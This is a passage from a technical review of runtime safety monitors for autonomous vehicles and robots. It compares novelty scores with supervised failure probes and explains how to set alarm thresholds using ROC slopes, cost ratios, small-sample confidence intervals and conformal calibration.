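Conditions can depart from normal without causing harm. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. They defined safety as keeping the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. Under many of the changed settings, the cart's motion became very improbable given the training data, but the network kept the pole and cart well within these limits, so an alarm based on unfamiliarity would have been false.

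Lin and colleagues therefore drop novelty and predict the safety margin itself. For a car that must stay 0.3 metres from any wall, their monitor works as follows:

1. A neural network predicts the car's path over the next five time steps from its last five states.
2. The monitor finds the closest approach to a wall along that path and subtracts 0.3 metres. A negative result means a predicted violation.
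3. It compares this margin with a correction based on how over-optimistic its recent predictions turned out to be. If the margin is smaller than the correction, it raises an alarm.

The alarm goes off when the correction is larger than the predicted margin, for example when the correction is 0.6 metres and the margin is 0.5 metres. Adaptive conformal prediction sets the correction, raising it after a prediction error exceeds it and lowering it slightly otherwise. Over a long run, about 10% of prediction errors exceed the correction, whatever the conditions.

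In one test, a simulated model car lost five of its 21 laser distance readings. Prediction without correction caught 48% of the violations with 100% precision, and the adaptive correction raised the detection rate to 56%. Lin and colleagues then retrained the path predictor on episodes it had predicted badly, which raised the detection rate to 94% but cut precision to 76%. Alarms came an average of 4.75 steps ahead, out of a possible five. Most of the improvement therefore came from retraining on the new conditions. In this test the retraining gave crashes 80% of the weight, so the direct approach also needed hazardous examples.

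The long-run guarantee gives weak protection against rare events. It allows the monitor's error to exceed its correction in 10% of windows, and the example vehicle's hazards are far rarer than that, so every hazard could fall among the permitted errors. Lin and colleagues also assume error-free knowledge of the car's state, the map and every obstacle. If the perception system overlooks a pedestrian, the monitor calculates its safety margin without that pedestrian and may miss an impending collision. Direct monitoring is the better choice when the danger comes from where the vehicle is heading and the sensors are reliable, but it cannot replace a check on perception.

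### An audit of driving monitors

The most direct test of novelty scores on driving networks comes from Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They compared three kinds of monitor on the same frames:

- A novelty score, here the Gaussian mixture score applied to internal features reduced to 128 numbers.
- A supervised probe, which is a small network trained on labelled successes and failures to predict failure from internal features.
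- A monitor without internal access, also trained on labelled failures, which reads only what the driving system outputs and, for the planner, the vehicle's own state and driving command.

They studied two systems. LaneSegNet draws a map of nearby lanes from seven cameras, and a frame counted as a failure if the lanes it drew were more than half a metre from the true ones on average. VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds. For the main VAD test, a frame counted as a failure if the plan was more than 2 metres from the human driver's path on average, or if it hit another road user whom the human driver had avoided. The AUROCs for predicting these failures were:

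| Monitor | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of internal features (best version) | 0.729 | 0.526 |
| Supervised probe on internal features | 0.780 | 0.844 |
| Trained monitor without internal access | 0.825 | 0.900 |
| The same monitor with internal features added | 0.811 | 0.890 |

Novelty was somewhat predictive of lane errors but almost useless for predicting planning errors, where another version of the score had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. More surprisingly, adding internal features to a monitor that already used the model's outputs gave no measurable improvement. For LaneSegNet, adding them changed the AUROC by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.008).

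The VAD column exaggerates the weakness of novelty, though. Advani and colleagues computed novelty on camera features and on a bird's-eye-view layer, while the probe read the planner's features, so the rise from 0.526 to 0.844 reflects both the labels and a better layer. They also averaged the VAD features over the whole image or scene. On LaneSegNet, novelty scored 0.636 with features averaged this way and 0.729 with a bird's-eye-view summary that kept a coarse 2-by-2 layout. The fairest comparison is on that bird's-eye-view layer, where a probe scored 0.773, so labels helped, but far less than the VAD scores suggest. Nobody has yet published a novelty score for the VAD planner's features on this test.

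A monitor that reads the planned path also has an unfair advantage if failure is defined as the path differing from a human's. Advani and colleagues therefore added two physical tests whose labels depend on information that this monitor lacks. The first counted a plan as a failure if it touched the edge of the road when the human driver's path did not. The monitor without internal access still beat the probe, by 0.818 to 0.780. The second counted a plan as a failure if it passed within a metre of another road user. The monitor and the probe scored about the same on this test, at 0.703 and 0.705, and neither predicted failures well. Near-collisions were the hardest of all these failures to predict, although they are arguably the closest to what an operator fears.

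Some of the high scores also reflect the type of manoeuvre. One test counted a plan as a failure if its final heading differed from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. This happens mostly in turns, so a monitor that used only the driving command scored 0.795, compared with 0.910 for the probe. Among sharply curving paths, however, every monitor was close to chance. A threshold on such a score would trigger alarms at junctions but do little to distinguish dangerous turns from safe ones.

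The audit covers only two models. The VAD tests are open-loop: the planner's output never steered a car, so a bad plan had no consequences and the planner had no chance to correct itself. The lane test excludes frames in which LaneSegNet matched no true lane, so it misses some of the worst errors. The failures are also common, with 1,606 among the 5,119 frames of the main VAD test (31%), about 1.1 million times the example vehicle's base rate. Frequent disagreements with a human driver may have quite different causes from rare crashes.

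In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) let three driving networks, including VAD, steer a simulated car. Their probe uses the networks' internal features for other road users, the car itself and the map to predict whether a collision, traffic violation or departure from the route will occur within two seconds. Its AUROC was between 0.833 and 0.868, compared with 0.715 to 0.810 for a simpler score that measures how erratic recent plans and controls are. Despite its higher AUROC, the probe gave advance warning of more failures on only one of the three networks when alarms were raised in 5% of safe frames. It warned of 50%, 73% and 71% of the failures on the three networks, compared with 51%, 57% and 72% for the simpler score.

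Liang and colleagues showed that a probe can transfer to new roads. On two further sets of routes, the AUROC ranged from 0.769 to 0.923. With unchanged thresholds, the monitors raised alarms in 2.7% to 6.4% of safe frames and caught 50% to 72% of failures. The study did not test a novelty score or a trained monitor of outputs, so its results don't establish whether internal features are worth reading.

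### The case for novelty scores

The best-performing monitors in the audit all learned from labelled failures, including the one without internal access. The example vehicle would have to drive for about 16 million hours to encounter 1,606 hazards, the number of failures in VAD's validation frames alone. An engineer without failures to train on cannot replace the monitor that scored 0.526 with the one that scored 0.900, and can only choose among methods that need only normal data.

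Robot arms offer a better test, because their failures are easy to produce. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) monitored two networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They applied the Mahalanobis distance to the last layer, with a separate average and covariance for each position in the planned sequence of movements. These robots plan several movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. A second score, computed from the outputs alone, measures how much the overlapping parts disagree. Neither score needs examples of failure.

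On a large simulated benchmark with one of the networks, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.87 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.96 for disagreement between plans. The distance tended to give earlier warnings, because the disagreement score has to be averaged over time to be reliable. An alarm triggered by either score reached 0.94 and had the best balance of precision and speed. With the other network, disagreement was better in both respects, and adding the distance slightly worsened the average result. Disagreement caught jerky movements, while the distance did better when the arm kept retrying the same action or fell back on a default movement. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops or smoothly carries out the wrong instruction.

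Novelty scores have looked more useful in other robot studies. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of score on robots trained for a single task, and got the best results from learned models of what normal features look like. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines a novelty score with a measure of how uncertain the robot's planned actions are, partly because recent robots often cope with brief or mild unfamiliarity. Novelty seems to work best when normal operation is narrow, as it is for an arm that repeats one task, and driving on public roads is far more varied.

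In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on successful and failed attempts at some tasks and tested it on others, to see what happens when normal operation widens. On the training tasks, the average AUROC was 0.81 for the probe and 0.80 for a Mahalanobis score. On new tasks, the probe fell to 0.78 and the Mahalanobis score to 0.67. The Mahalanobis score presumably fell further because a new task looks unfamiliar even when the robot performs it well. That score did not measure novelty alone, because it subtracted the distance to failed attempts from the distance to successful ones. The result still counts against the idea that distance scores are naturally more robust in new surroundings.

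### Failure types missing from the training data

New roads and new tasks can still produce the kinds of failure a probe was trained on. Hazards unlike any in its training set are more worrying, and most of the evidence on them comes from outside driving.

In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), a classifier of coloured digits whose only training anomalies were blue learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly and missed digits in other unusual colours. Its AUROC over all anomalies was 0.75, while a detector trained with unrelated images in place of real anomalies reached 0.98. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021), the harm from training on labelled anomalies depended on what they looked like. When they resembled normal data, training on them improved the detection of similar anomalies but made the detection of different ones much worse. This is a concern for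 driving, where the failures that engineers manage to collect may well be mild and look much like ordinary traffic.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave a classifier an extra class for "anything else". They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly at rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

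Real failure logs are similarly biased. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that they over-represent severe and easily recognised faults. Its supervised detector missed a downward drift in one sensor because the training period contained no downward failure. The evidence closest to driving comes from *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (2023), which trained detectors on one pattern of abnormal vehicle path and tested them on another. It reports that the detectors overfitted, although even those trained on a different pattern detected abnormal sideways movements fairly easily.

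Neither Advani and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested a probe on a type of failure left out of its training and compared it with a novelty score on the same layer of a driving network. This would not be hard for Liang and colleagues, who already label collisions with moving objects, collisions with static objects and rule violations separately. Until someone runs the test, an engineer with a few labelled failures has good reason to train a probe on them and run a novelty score alongside it, although this adds a second source of false alarms.

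## Choosing a threshold on the ROC curve

Engineers have to choose a threshold whether the score comes from a distance formula or a trained probe. Suppose for now that they have enough labelled hazards to draw an accurate ROC curve. Lowering the threshold moves the monitor up and to the right along the curve, and the engineers must decide how far to lower it.

### The slope at which to stop

As before, p is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm compared with raising the alarm in time. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost per case, here per window:

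expected cost = p × (1 − D) × C_miss + (1 − p) × F × C_FA.

Lowering the threshold a little raises D by a small amount ΔD and F by a small amount ΔF. This saves p × ΔD × C_miss in misses and adds (1 − p) × ΔF × C_FA in false alarms. The change pays for itself as long as

ΔD / ΔF > (1 − p)/p × C_FA/C_miss.

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. The curve usually starts steep and flattens as the threshold drops, so the engineer should keep lowering the threshold until the slope falls to the value on the right side. In Provost and Fawcett's example, safe cases outnumber hazardous ones five to one. If both errors are equally bad, the best slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best slope is 1/5, so the threshold should be much lower.

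For the example vehicle, if a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the best slope is 3.6 million divided by 100,000, or about 36. Each extra percentage point of false alarms then has to bring 36 extra points of detection. Since the detection rate cannot exceed 100%, any monitor for this vehicle with a false alarm rate above 1/36 (2.8%, or ten false alarms an hour) is worse than no monitor, even if it catches every hazard.

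A curve drawn from real data often has dents, where the slope falls and then rises again. Provost and Fawcett therefore stretch a line tightly over the top of the curve and consider only the thresholds that touch it. No combination of costs and base rate makes a threshold inside a dent the single best choice. *The VOROS* (2024) notes that when a straight segment of this line has exactly the required slope, the thresholds at its two ends are equally good.

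### Rules that leave the costs unstated

Every rule for choosing a threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even the rules many engineers prefer because they don't require stating that judgment. Each rule selects a point on the ROC curve, and the slope at that point, combined with the rate of hazardous events, determines the implied ratio.

**Youden's J** is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, J = D − F. It peaks where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, meaning that the two rates change equally fast. Smits (2010) points out in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that Youden's original paper described the index as treating both errors as equally undesirable, which is true only if half of all cases are positive. At a base rate of 25%, maximising J means counting a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. For the example vehicle, it means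 counting a miss as about 3.6 million times as bad.

**The geometric mean** combines the detection rate D with the specificity 1 − F, the share of safe cases that raise no alarm: G = √(D × (1 − F)). G is highest where the slope of the ROC curve equals D/(1 − F). When false alarms are rare, this slope is at most slightly above 1, so the rule has the same problem as Youden's J.

**F1** combines precision and detection rate. With TP, FP and FN as the numbers of hits, false alarms and misses,

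F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that F1 is highest when the monitor raises an alarm whenever the odds of a hazard, given the score, are at least TP/(TP + FP + FN). Under the cost rule, the cut-off for the odds is C_FA/C_miss. Maximizing F1 therefore implies a cost for a miss that depends on how well the monitor performs, not on how much harm a miss does. If the score carries no information, F1 is highest when the monitor always raises an alarm.

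**The Neyman-Pearson rule** caps one error rate and minimises the other. It usually maximises the detection rate D subject to F ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. For a single score, this means using the lowest threshold that keeps F at or below α, which an engineer can find from safe windows alone. An engineer can instead cap the miss rate and minimise false alarms, but that requires data from hazardous cases.

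The table compares the rules on the earlier example of two bell curves, but with the hazardous scores shifted up by 3 standard deviations instead of 1. The AUROC is 0.983, higher than that of any driving monitor in the audit by Advani and colleagues. The table measures costs in false alarms and assumes that the true cost of a miss is 100,000 false alarms.

| Rule | Slope | Implied cost of a miss | Hazards caught | False alarms per hour | Total cost per 10,000 hours |
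|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J or geometric mean | 1 | 3.6 million | 93% | 24 | 247,000 |
| Minimum expected cost | 36 | 100,000 | 62% | 1.3 | 51,000 |
| False alarm rate capped at 0.1% | 118 | 30,500 | 46% | 0.36 | 57,000 |
| F1 | 40,000 | 89 | 2% | one in 12,000 hours | 98,000 |
| No monitor | – | – | 0% | 0 | 100,000 |

Youden's J produces a monitor that raises too many alarms and costs about two and a half times as much as having no monitor. F1 produces one that alarms too rarely, almost never. The 0.1% cap comes close to the best result, but only because 0.1% happens to suit these costs.

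Youden's J can still suit other uses. Smits defends it for health screening in populations where the disease is rare, because a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. Hahn, Voets and colleagues used it to set an alarm for a network that judges weld quality (*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, 2025). They scored validation examples and chose the threshold that best separated those the network had classified correctly from those it had misclassified. An alarm there leads to new labels and retraining, so a false one wastes some money but doesn't stop a vehicle. Even in such uses, the rule is right only if the costs of errors match the ones it implies.

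### Why AUROC cannot choose the threshold

AUROC summarizes the whole ROC curve in one number, so it can't be used to choose a threshold. It also averages over false alarm rates too high to be usable, so a monitor with a higher AUROC can detect fewer hazardous events at usable rates.

We can compare the monitor from the table, A, with a hypothetical monitor B that scores 85% of hazards above every safe window but cannot distinguish the other 15% from safe windows. B's AUROC is 0.925, well below A's 0.983, but at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, B catches 85% of hazards while A catches 46%. A catches more hazards than B only at false alarm rates that would make the vehicle undriveable.

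Something similar happens with real detectors. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested a detector called ODIN on a network trained to classify small photographs. With images of house numbers as the OOD set, its AUROC was 89.9%, which many researchers would call good. But at a threshold where 5% of normal images raised an alarm, it missed 50.9% of the house numbers. A threshold chosen to balance the two errors on a different OOD set reduced the misses to 17.0% but increased false alarms to 19.6% of normal images.

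**Partial AUROC** keeps only the part of the curve up to a maximum false alarm rate β. Dividing that area by β gives the average detection rate over the acceptable range:

average detection rate = (1/β) × ∫ D(F) dF, from F = 0 to β.

With β at 0.1%, the result is about 36% for A and 85% for B, which ranks them correctly. A second version also sets a minimum detection rate and measures only the area above it. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) argues for this version because thresholds with unacceptably low detection rates can otherwise give the worse monitor the larger partial area. Both versions suit rare hazards much better than the full area does, but they require the engineer to choose β, and justifying that choice takes much of the same analysis as choosing a threshold.

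**Precision-recall curves** plot precision against detection rate (also called recall). Precision depends on the base rate, so an engineer can learn almost nothing about precision on the road from a curve based on a test set that is half hazards. Researchers often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for rare events. *What Information Matters?* (2026), for example, describes AUROC as potentially too optimistic when OOD cases are rare and AUPRC as more suitable.

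McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this advice is wrong in general. Of the 424 papers they found making the claim, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that had not made it. Their mathematical argument is that the two areas weight mistakes differently. Suppose the engineer sets the threshold at each hazardous case's score in turn and notes the false alarm rate. AUROC is 1 minus the average of those rates. AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of all cases that would raise an alarm, so it gives much more weight to mistakes among the highest scores. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between them should depend on which mistakes matter, however rare hazardous cases are. They recommend AUROC when misses are especially harmful, because the threshold will then probably be low.

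That last step doesn't hold for the example vehicle. A miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, but safe windows are so much more common than hazardous ones that monitor A's best threshold still has a false alarm rate of only 0.35%. Nearly all of the AUROC comes from higher false alarm rates. The AUPRC depends almost entirely on the 2% or so of hazards with the most extreme scores, because precision at A's best threshold is about 0.005% and hazards caught near that threshold add practically nothing to the area. For hazards this rare, both areas mostly measure performance away from the best threshold. McDermott and colleagues themselves distinguish the areas from the full curves, which someone planning a deployment can use to see what each setting would do.

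AUROC also does not measure how wide a gap separates the scores of normal and OOD images. Two detectors that separate the images perfectly both have an AUROC of 100%, even if one leaves a wide gap and the other leaves so little that a slightly misplaced threshold would ruin its performance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore plot the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average the areas under the two curves. This average, called AUTC, is 0% for a perfect detector and 50% for one no better than chance. Two imaginary detectors with perfect AUROCs scored 5.2% and 42.7%.

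The plot is useful because it shows how sharply the errors change near a chosen setting. The summary number is less useful for rare hazards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the area under the false alarm curve equals the average score of the safe cases, and the area under the miss curve equals 1 minus the average score of the hazardous cases. So

AUTC = ½ × (1 + average safe score − average hazardous score).

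The AUTC depends only on the average scores of the safe and OOD inputs, while false alarms on a vehicle come from the highest-scoring one in a thousand safe windows. The Mahalanobis distance also has no upper limit, so an engineer has to rescale it to the 0-to-1 range first, and different rescalings give different AUTCs for the same ROC curve. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the AUTC depends on the scale and gives both errors equal weight. They recommend also reporting both error rates at a fixed threshold, and using the same threshold for every OOD set because a deployed system won't know which kind of OOD input it will receive.

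### The 95% convention and its reversed labels

Most OOD papers report results at one fixed point, usually as FPR95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. But researchers disagree about which class is positive.

- Some count normal inputs as positive. The threshold then lets 95% of normal inputs pass, so 5% raise a false alarm, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, does this, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).
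- Others count OOD inputs as positive. The threshold then catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm. *What Information Matters?* and Mittag and colleagues use this version.

The two versions can give very different results, so a reader who confuses them could think a monitor either quite good or hopeless. For monitor B, the first version gives 14%, because at a 5% false alarm rate the monitor misses nearly all of the 15% of hazards that look safe. The second gives 67%, because catching two thirds of those hazards means raising an alarm in two thirds of safe windows.

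A paper's definition of "positive" doesn't always show which group the 95% refers to. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, counts OOD images as positive but measures its FPR at the point where 95% of the normal data are classified correctly. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that papers citing one another had switched between the versions without explanation. It is safer to check which group the 95% refers to than to rely on the metric's name. Some papers avoid the confusion. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025), for example, reports the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate.

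Neither version suits a vehicle. The first allows 18 false alarms an hour, above the limit of ten at which the example vehicle would be better off without a monitor. The second fixes the detection rate at 95% however many false alarms result, and it sets the threshold from the OOD test cases, so the threshold changes with each test set. Mittag and colleagues also found that AUROC, the error at this fixed point and the delay before an alarm could each rank a different detector first. An engineer therefore has to decide which of these measures matters most before choosing a detector.

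### What ten hazards can show

So far we have assumed that the ROC curve is accurate. Suppose the engineers have plenty of data from ordinary driving but only ten hazards. They can estimate the false alarm rate fairly precisely at every threshold, but their estimate of the detection rate can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. The ROC curve becomes a staircase with ten steps, and its slope is either zero or infinite. The cost rule still works if they apply it to whole steps. At a slope of 36, lowering the threshold to catch one more of the ten hazards is worthwhile if the false alarm rate rises by less than 10/36 of a percentage point, which is one extra false alarm an hour.

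The earlier example of one miss in ten hazards gave a rough idea of how uncertain each step's height is, and the exact range is easy to calculate. Suppose that a threshold fixed in advance catches nine of the ten. The exact 95% binomial interval (the Clopper-Pearson interval) contains every true detection rate that is reasonably compatible with that result:

- The lower limit is the rate at which nine or more hits would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving 10D⁹(1 − D) + D¹⁰ = 0.025 gives D = 55.5%.
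- The upper limit is the rate at which nine or fewer hits would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − D¹⁰ = 0.025 gives D = 99.7%.

The miss rate could therefore be from 0.3% to 44.5%. If one miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the expected harm from misses over 10,000 hours could equal that of as few as about 250 false alarms or as many as 44,500. Detecting 90 out of 100 hazards would narrow the interval for the detection rate to between 82% and 95%. Both calculations assume that hazards are independent. If five of the ten happened at the same junction in the same fog, the true uncertainty is larger.

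Using the same ten hazards to pick the threshold makes the problem worse. On a staircase-shaped ROC curve, the best threshold always lies just below the score of one of the observed hazards. If it were any lower, the engineer could raise it and get fewer false alarms without missing any more hazards. The monitor therefore barely catches at least one hazard in the sample, and it would miss a new one that scored only slightly lower.

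Suppose the engineer wants a miss rate of at most 10% and sets the threshold just below the second-lowest of the ten hazardous scores, so the monitor misses one. The observed miss rate is 10%, but the true miss rate would average 2/11, or 18%. It would exceed 10% whenever fewer than two of the ten hazards came from the lowest-scoring tenth of all hazards, which happens about 74% of the time.

With more data, the true false positive rate exceeds the target by less, but it can still exceed it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, split evenly between the two classes. In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false positive rate at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages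 the error over several parts of the data, did no better. Tong and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold that leaves a margin for chance.

In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled questionnaire data from 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression. In the full data, the cut-off with the highest Youden's J was 8. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people, each with about ten cases of depression, and found the best cut-off in each sample. It ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples had a best cut-off of 8. On average, the samples overstated the share of cases caught by 6.4 percentage points. With 1,000 people per sample, the range narrowed to between 5 and 11 and the overstatement fell to 1.8 points. When they instead used a cut-off of 8 in every sample, the average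 bias was close to zero.

An engineer can avoid this bias by fixing the threshold before looking at the hazards, or by choosing it on some of the hazards and testing it on the others. With only ten hazards, fixing it in advance is usually better, because splitting them in half leaves five for testing, and the detection rate can then be measured only in steps of 20 percentage points.

Neither approach protects against a change in conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of object detectors that tuned thresholds on familiar validation images and kept them for unfamiliar ones. In one, most of the detector's errors on a different driving dataset were missed objects. In the other, recalibration made the detector's confidence more reliable in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. The thresholds in these studies did not guarantee a particular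 miss rate under the new conditions.

### When the costs are guesses

The weakness of the cost rule is that nobody knows whether a missed hazard is as bad as 100,000 false alarms. Some hazards end in a scratched bumper and others in a death, and how bad a false alarm is depends on the fallback. The base rate is uncertain too. If the estimate of one hazard per 10,000 hours comes from observing ten hazards, the exact 95% interval for the expected count is 4.8 to 18.4, and the best slope could be anywhere from about 20 to 75.

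Provost and Fawcett designed their method for this situation because, in their experience, costs and base rates are seldom known precisely and often change. Only the ratio of the costs matters, and a range of plausible ratios corresponds to a section of the curve. For a rare hazard, it is far from enough to know which error is more important to avoid, although Smits suggests that it is. Everyone agrees that missing a hazard is worse than a false alarm, but this is compatible with every slope below 3.6 million, including the slopes at the disastrous thresholds from Youden's J and F1.

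Engineers can instead report several settings and what each would mean. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* did this for a scan that measures liver stiffness, using the slope rule to find the best cut-off in each of six scenarios. For monitor A, the settings might be these:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Slope | Hazards caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 360 | 32% | one in 10 hours |
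| 100,000 | 36 | 62% | 1.3 an hour |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 86% | 10 an hour |

Even with a table like this, a wrong guess can make the monitor worse than none. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms and the engineer uses the middle setting, the total loss is equivalent to about 16,500 false alarms per 10,000 hours, compared with 10,000 without a monitor. *Technical Note* (2011) describes weighting each possible severity of a miss and averaging the expected loss over all of them. This produces one answer, but the weights are also guesses and are harder for an outsider to question. The table seems better for a safety decision, because a regulator or operator can see what each setting involves and object to it.

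With only ten hazards to test on, the last column of the table would still be reliable, but the detection rates would not. The monitor would probably catch about three, six and nine hazards at the three settings. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the detection rates would then be 7% to 65%, 26% to 88% and 56% to 99.7%, all of which contain 60%.

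## Setting a threshold from normal operation alone

An engineer with no hazardous examples can still set the false alarm rate, because it depends only on the scores of safe windows. The miss rate then depends on the hazards the vehicle meets, and the engineer has to accept it without knowing what it is.

Suppose again that safe scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 3.09 gives the example vehicle its 0.1% false alarm rate. If hazards in dense fog produce the same curve shifted up by 4, the monitor misses 18% of them. If hazards involving an unfamiliar type of trailer shift it by only 2, the monitor misses 86%. The safe scores are identical in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from them which miss rate to expect. Tightening the target to one false alarm per 100 hours raises the threshold to 4.03 and the miss rates to 51% for the fog hazards and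 98% for the trailer hazards.

Real results vary as widely, as Kang and Seo found at five off-road sites. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) compared five detectors on a simulated humanoid robot, setting each threshold so that 0.5% of normal episodes raised an alarm. Their own detector caught 72% of the faults they introduced. The other four caught 38%, 34%, 34% and 16%, and the one that caught 16% had a higher AUROC than the two that caught 34%.

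### Quantiles and the conformal correction

The simplest method is to sort the scores from a calibration set of normal operation and pick the value that the desired share of scores exceeds. Sinha and colleagues set their drone's threshold this way. With 20 calibration scores and a target share of 5%, an engineer would choose the second-highest score, which leaves one of the 20 above it.

The empirical 95% quantile of 20 calibration scores, which is the second-highest score, is slightly too low a threshold for a 5% false alarm target. A new safe score is equally likely to land in any of 21 places in the ranking, and two of those are above the threshold. The expected false alarm rate is therefore 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the target.

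Conformal prediction corrects this by counting the new score as part of the ranking. With n calibration scores and a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 20 scores and a target of 5%, k is 20, so the threshold is the highest score and the expected false-alarm rate is 1/21, or 4.8%. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the calibration scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. If some hazardous cases are available, designers can use the same ranking argument to limit the miss rate instead.

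If k is larger than n, even the highest calibration score is too low to serve as the threshold. Only an infinite threshold satisfies the guarantee, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. To avoid this, n must be at least 1/α − 1. A 5% false-alarm rate needs at least 19 scores, and a 0.1% rate needs at least 999.

### One false alarm per 100 hours

For the example vehicle, one false alarm per 100 hours means one in 36,000 windows. The engineer needs at least 35,999 exchangeable windows, or 100 hours of driving, and the threshold is the highest score among them.

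However, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. A particular 100 hours may have been unusually quiet, which would make the threshold too low. The true false alarm rate exceeds twice the target for about 14% of such calibration sets and three times the target for about 5%. To be 95% sure of meeting the target with the highest score as the threshold, the engineer needs about 108,000 windows, or 300 hours.

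Real windows are also correlated. Suppose conditions change every five minutes and all 30 windows within each five-minute stretch get the same score. The 100 hours then contain only 1,200 independent scores, and the expected false alarm rate is about one window in 1,200, which is 30 times the target. However, those false alarms arrive in runs of 30, so the vehicle has only about one run per 100 hours. Whether the monitor meets its target therefore depends on whether the operator counts each run as one false alarm or as 30.

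It is cleaner to calibrate on whole drives, which takes about the same amount of driving as before but requires a weaker assumption. The engineer records the highest score from each one-hour drive and uses the highest of 99 such values as the threshold. If the drives are exchangeable, a new drive has at most a 1% chance of raising any false alarm, however strongly the windows within a drive are correlated. But even drives may not be exchangeable. For example, scores from 99 drives around one city in June are a poor guide to scores in January.

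### Adding a margin of standard deviations

Many engineers instead set the threshold at the mean of the normal scores plus a few standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, adding 4.03 standard deviations would give one false alarm in 36,000 windows. But novelty scores usually have a long tail of high values. In the earlier two-feature example, the Mahalanobis scores of Gaussian features have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the rule gives a threshold of about 10. About 0.65% of normal windows exceed it, which would give the vehicle 2.4 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one per 100 hours requires a threshold of 21.

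Munn and colleagues base their thresholds on the maximum calibration score instead of the mean. Their monitor scores each of the humanoid robot's sensor readings separately, 50 times a second. It raises an alarm if any reading's score exceeds its highest calibration value by more than five standard deviations, or if the average across readings exceeds its own limit by more than three standard deviations. They considered conformal prediction but thought it impractical for so many readings at such low false alarm rates. Their three one-minute calibration runs contain 9,000 time steps. If the robot had 100 readings, each with a false alarm rate of one in 9,000, it could have a false alarm as often as every two seconds.

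The extra margin prevents this, but nobody can calculate the resulting false alarm rate without knowing the shape of the tail. On the real robot, the monitor caught 54 of 63 anomalies and raised a false alarm in one of 15 normal runs, a ten-minute run. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of normal runs with a false alarm is 0.2% to 32%. A large margin can also delay alarms or cause misses, as Munn and colleagues acknowledge. Mittag and colleagues' slowest detector was late even without a margin.

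### Fitting a curve to the normal scores

A curve fitted to scores from normal operation can provide a threshold for a false alarm rate too low to observe directly. An early example for driving is SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Its neural network learns to reproduce camera images from normal driving, and an image's novelty score is the average squared difference between its pixels and those of its reproduction. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the scores of normal images. It then sets the threshold so that the share of the distribution above it equals the target false alarm rate.

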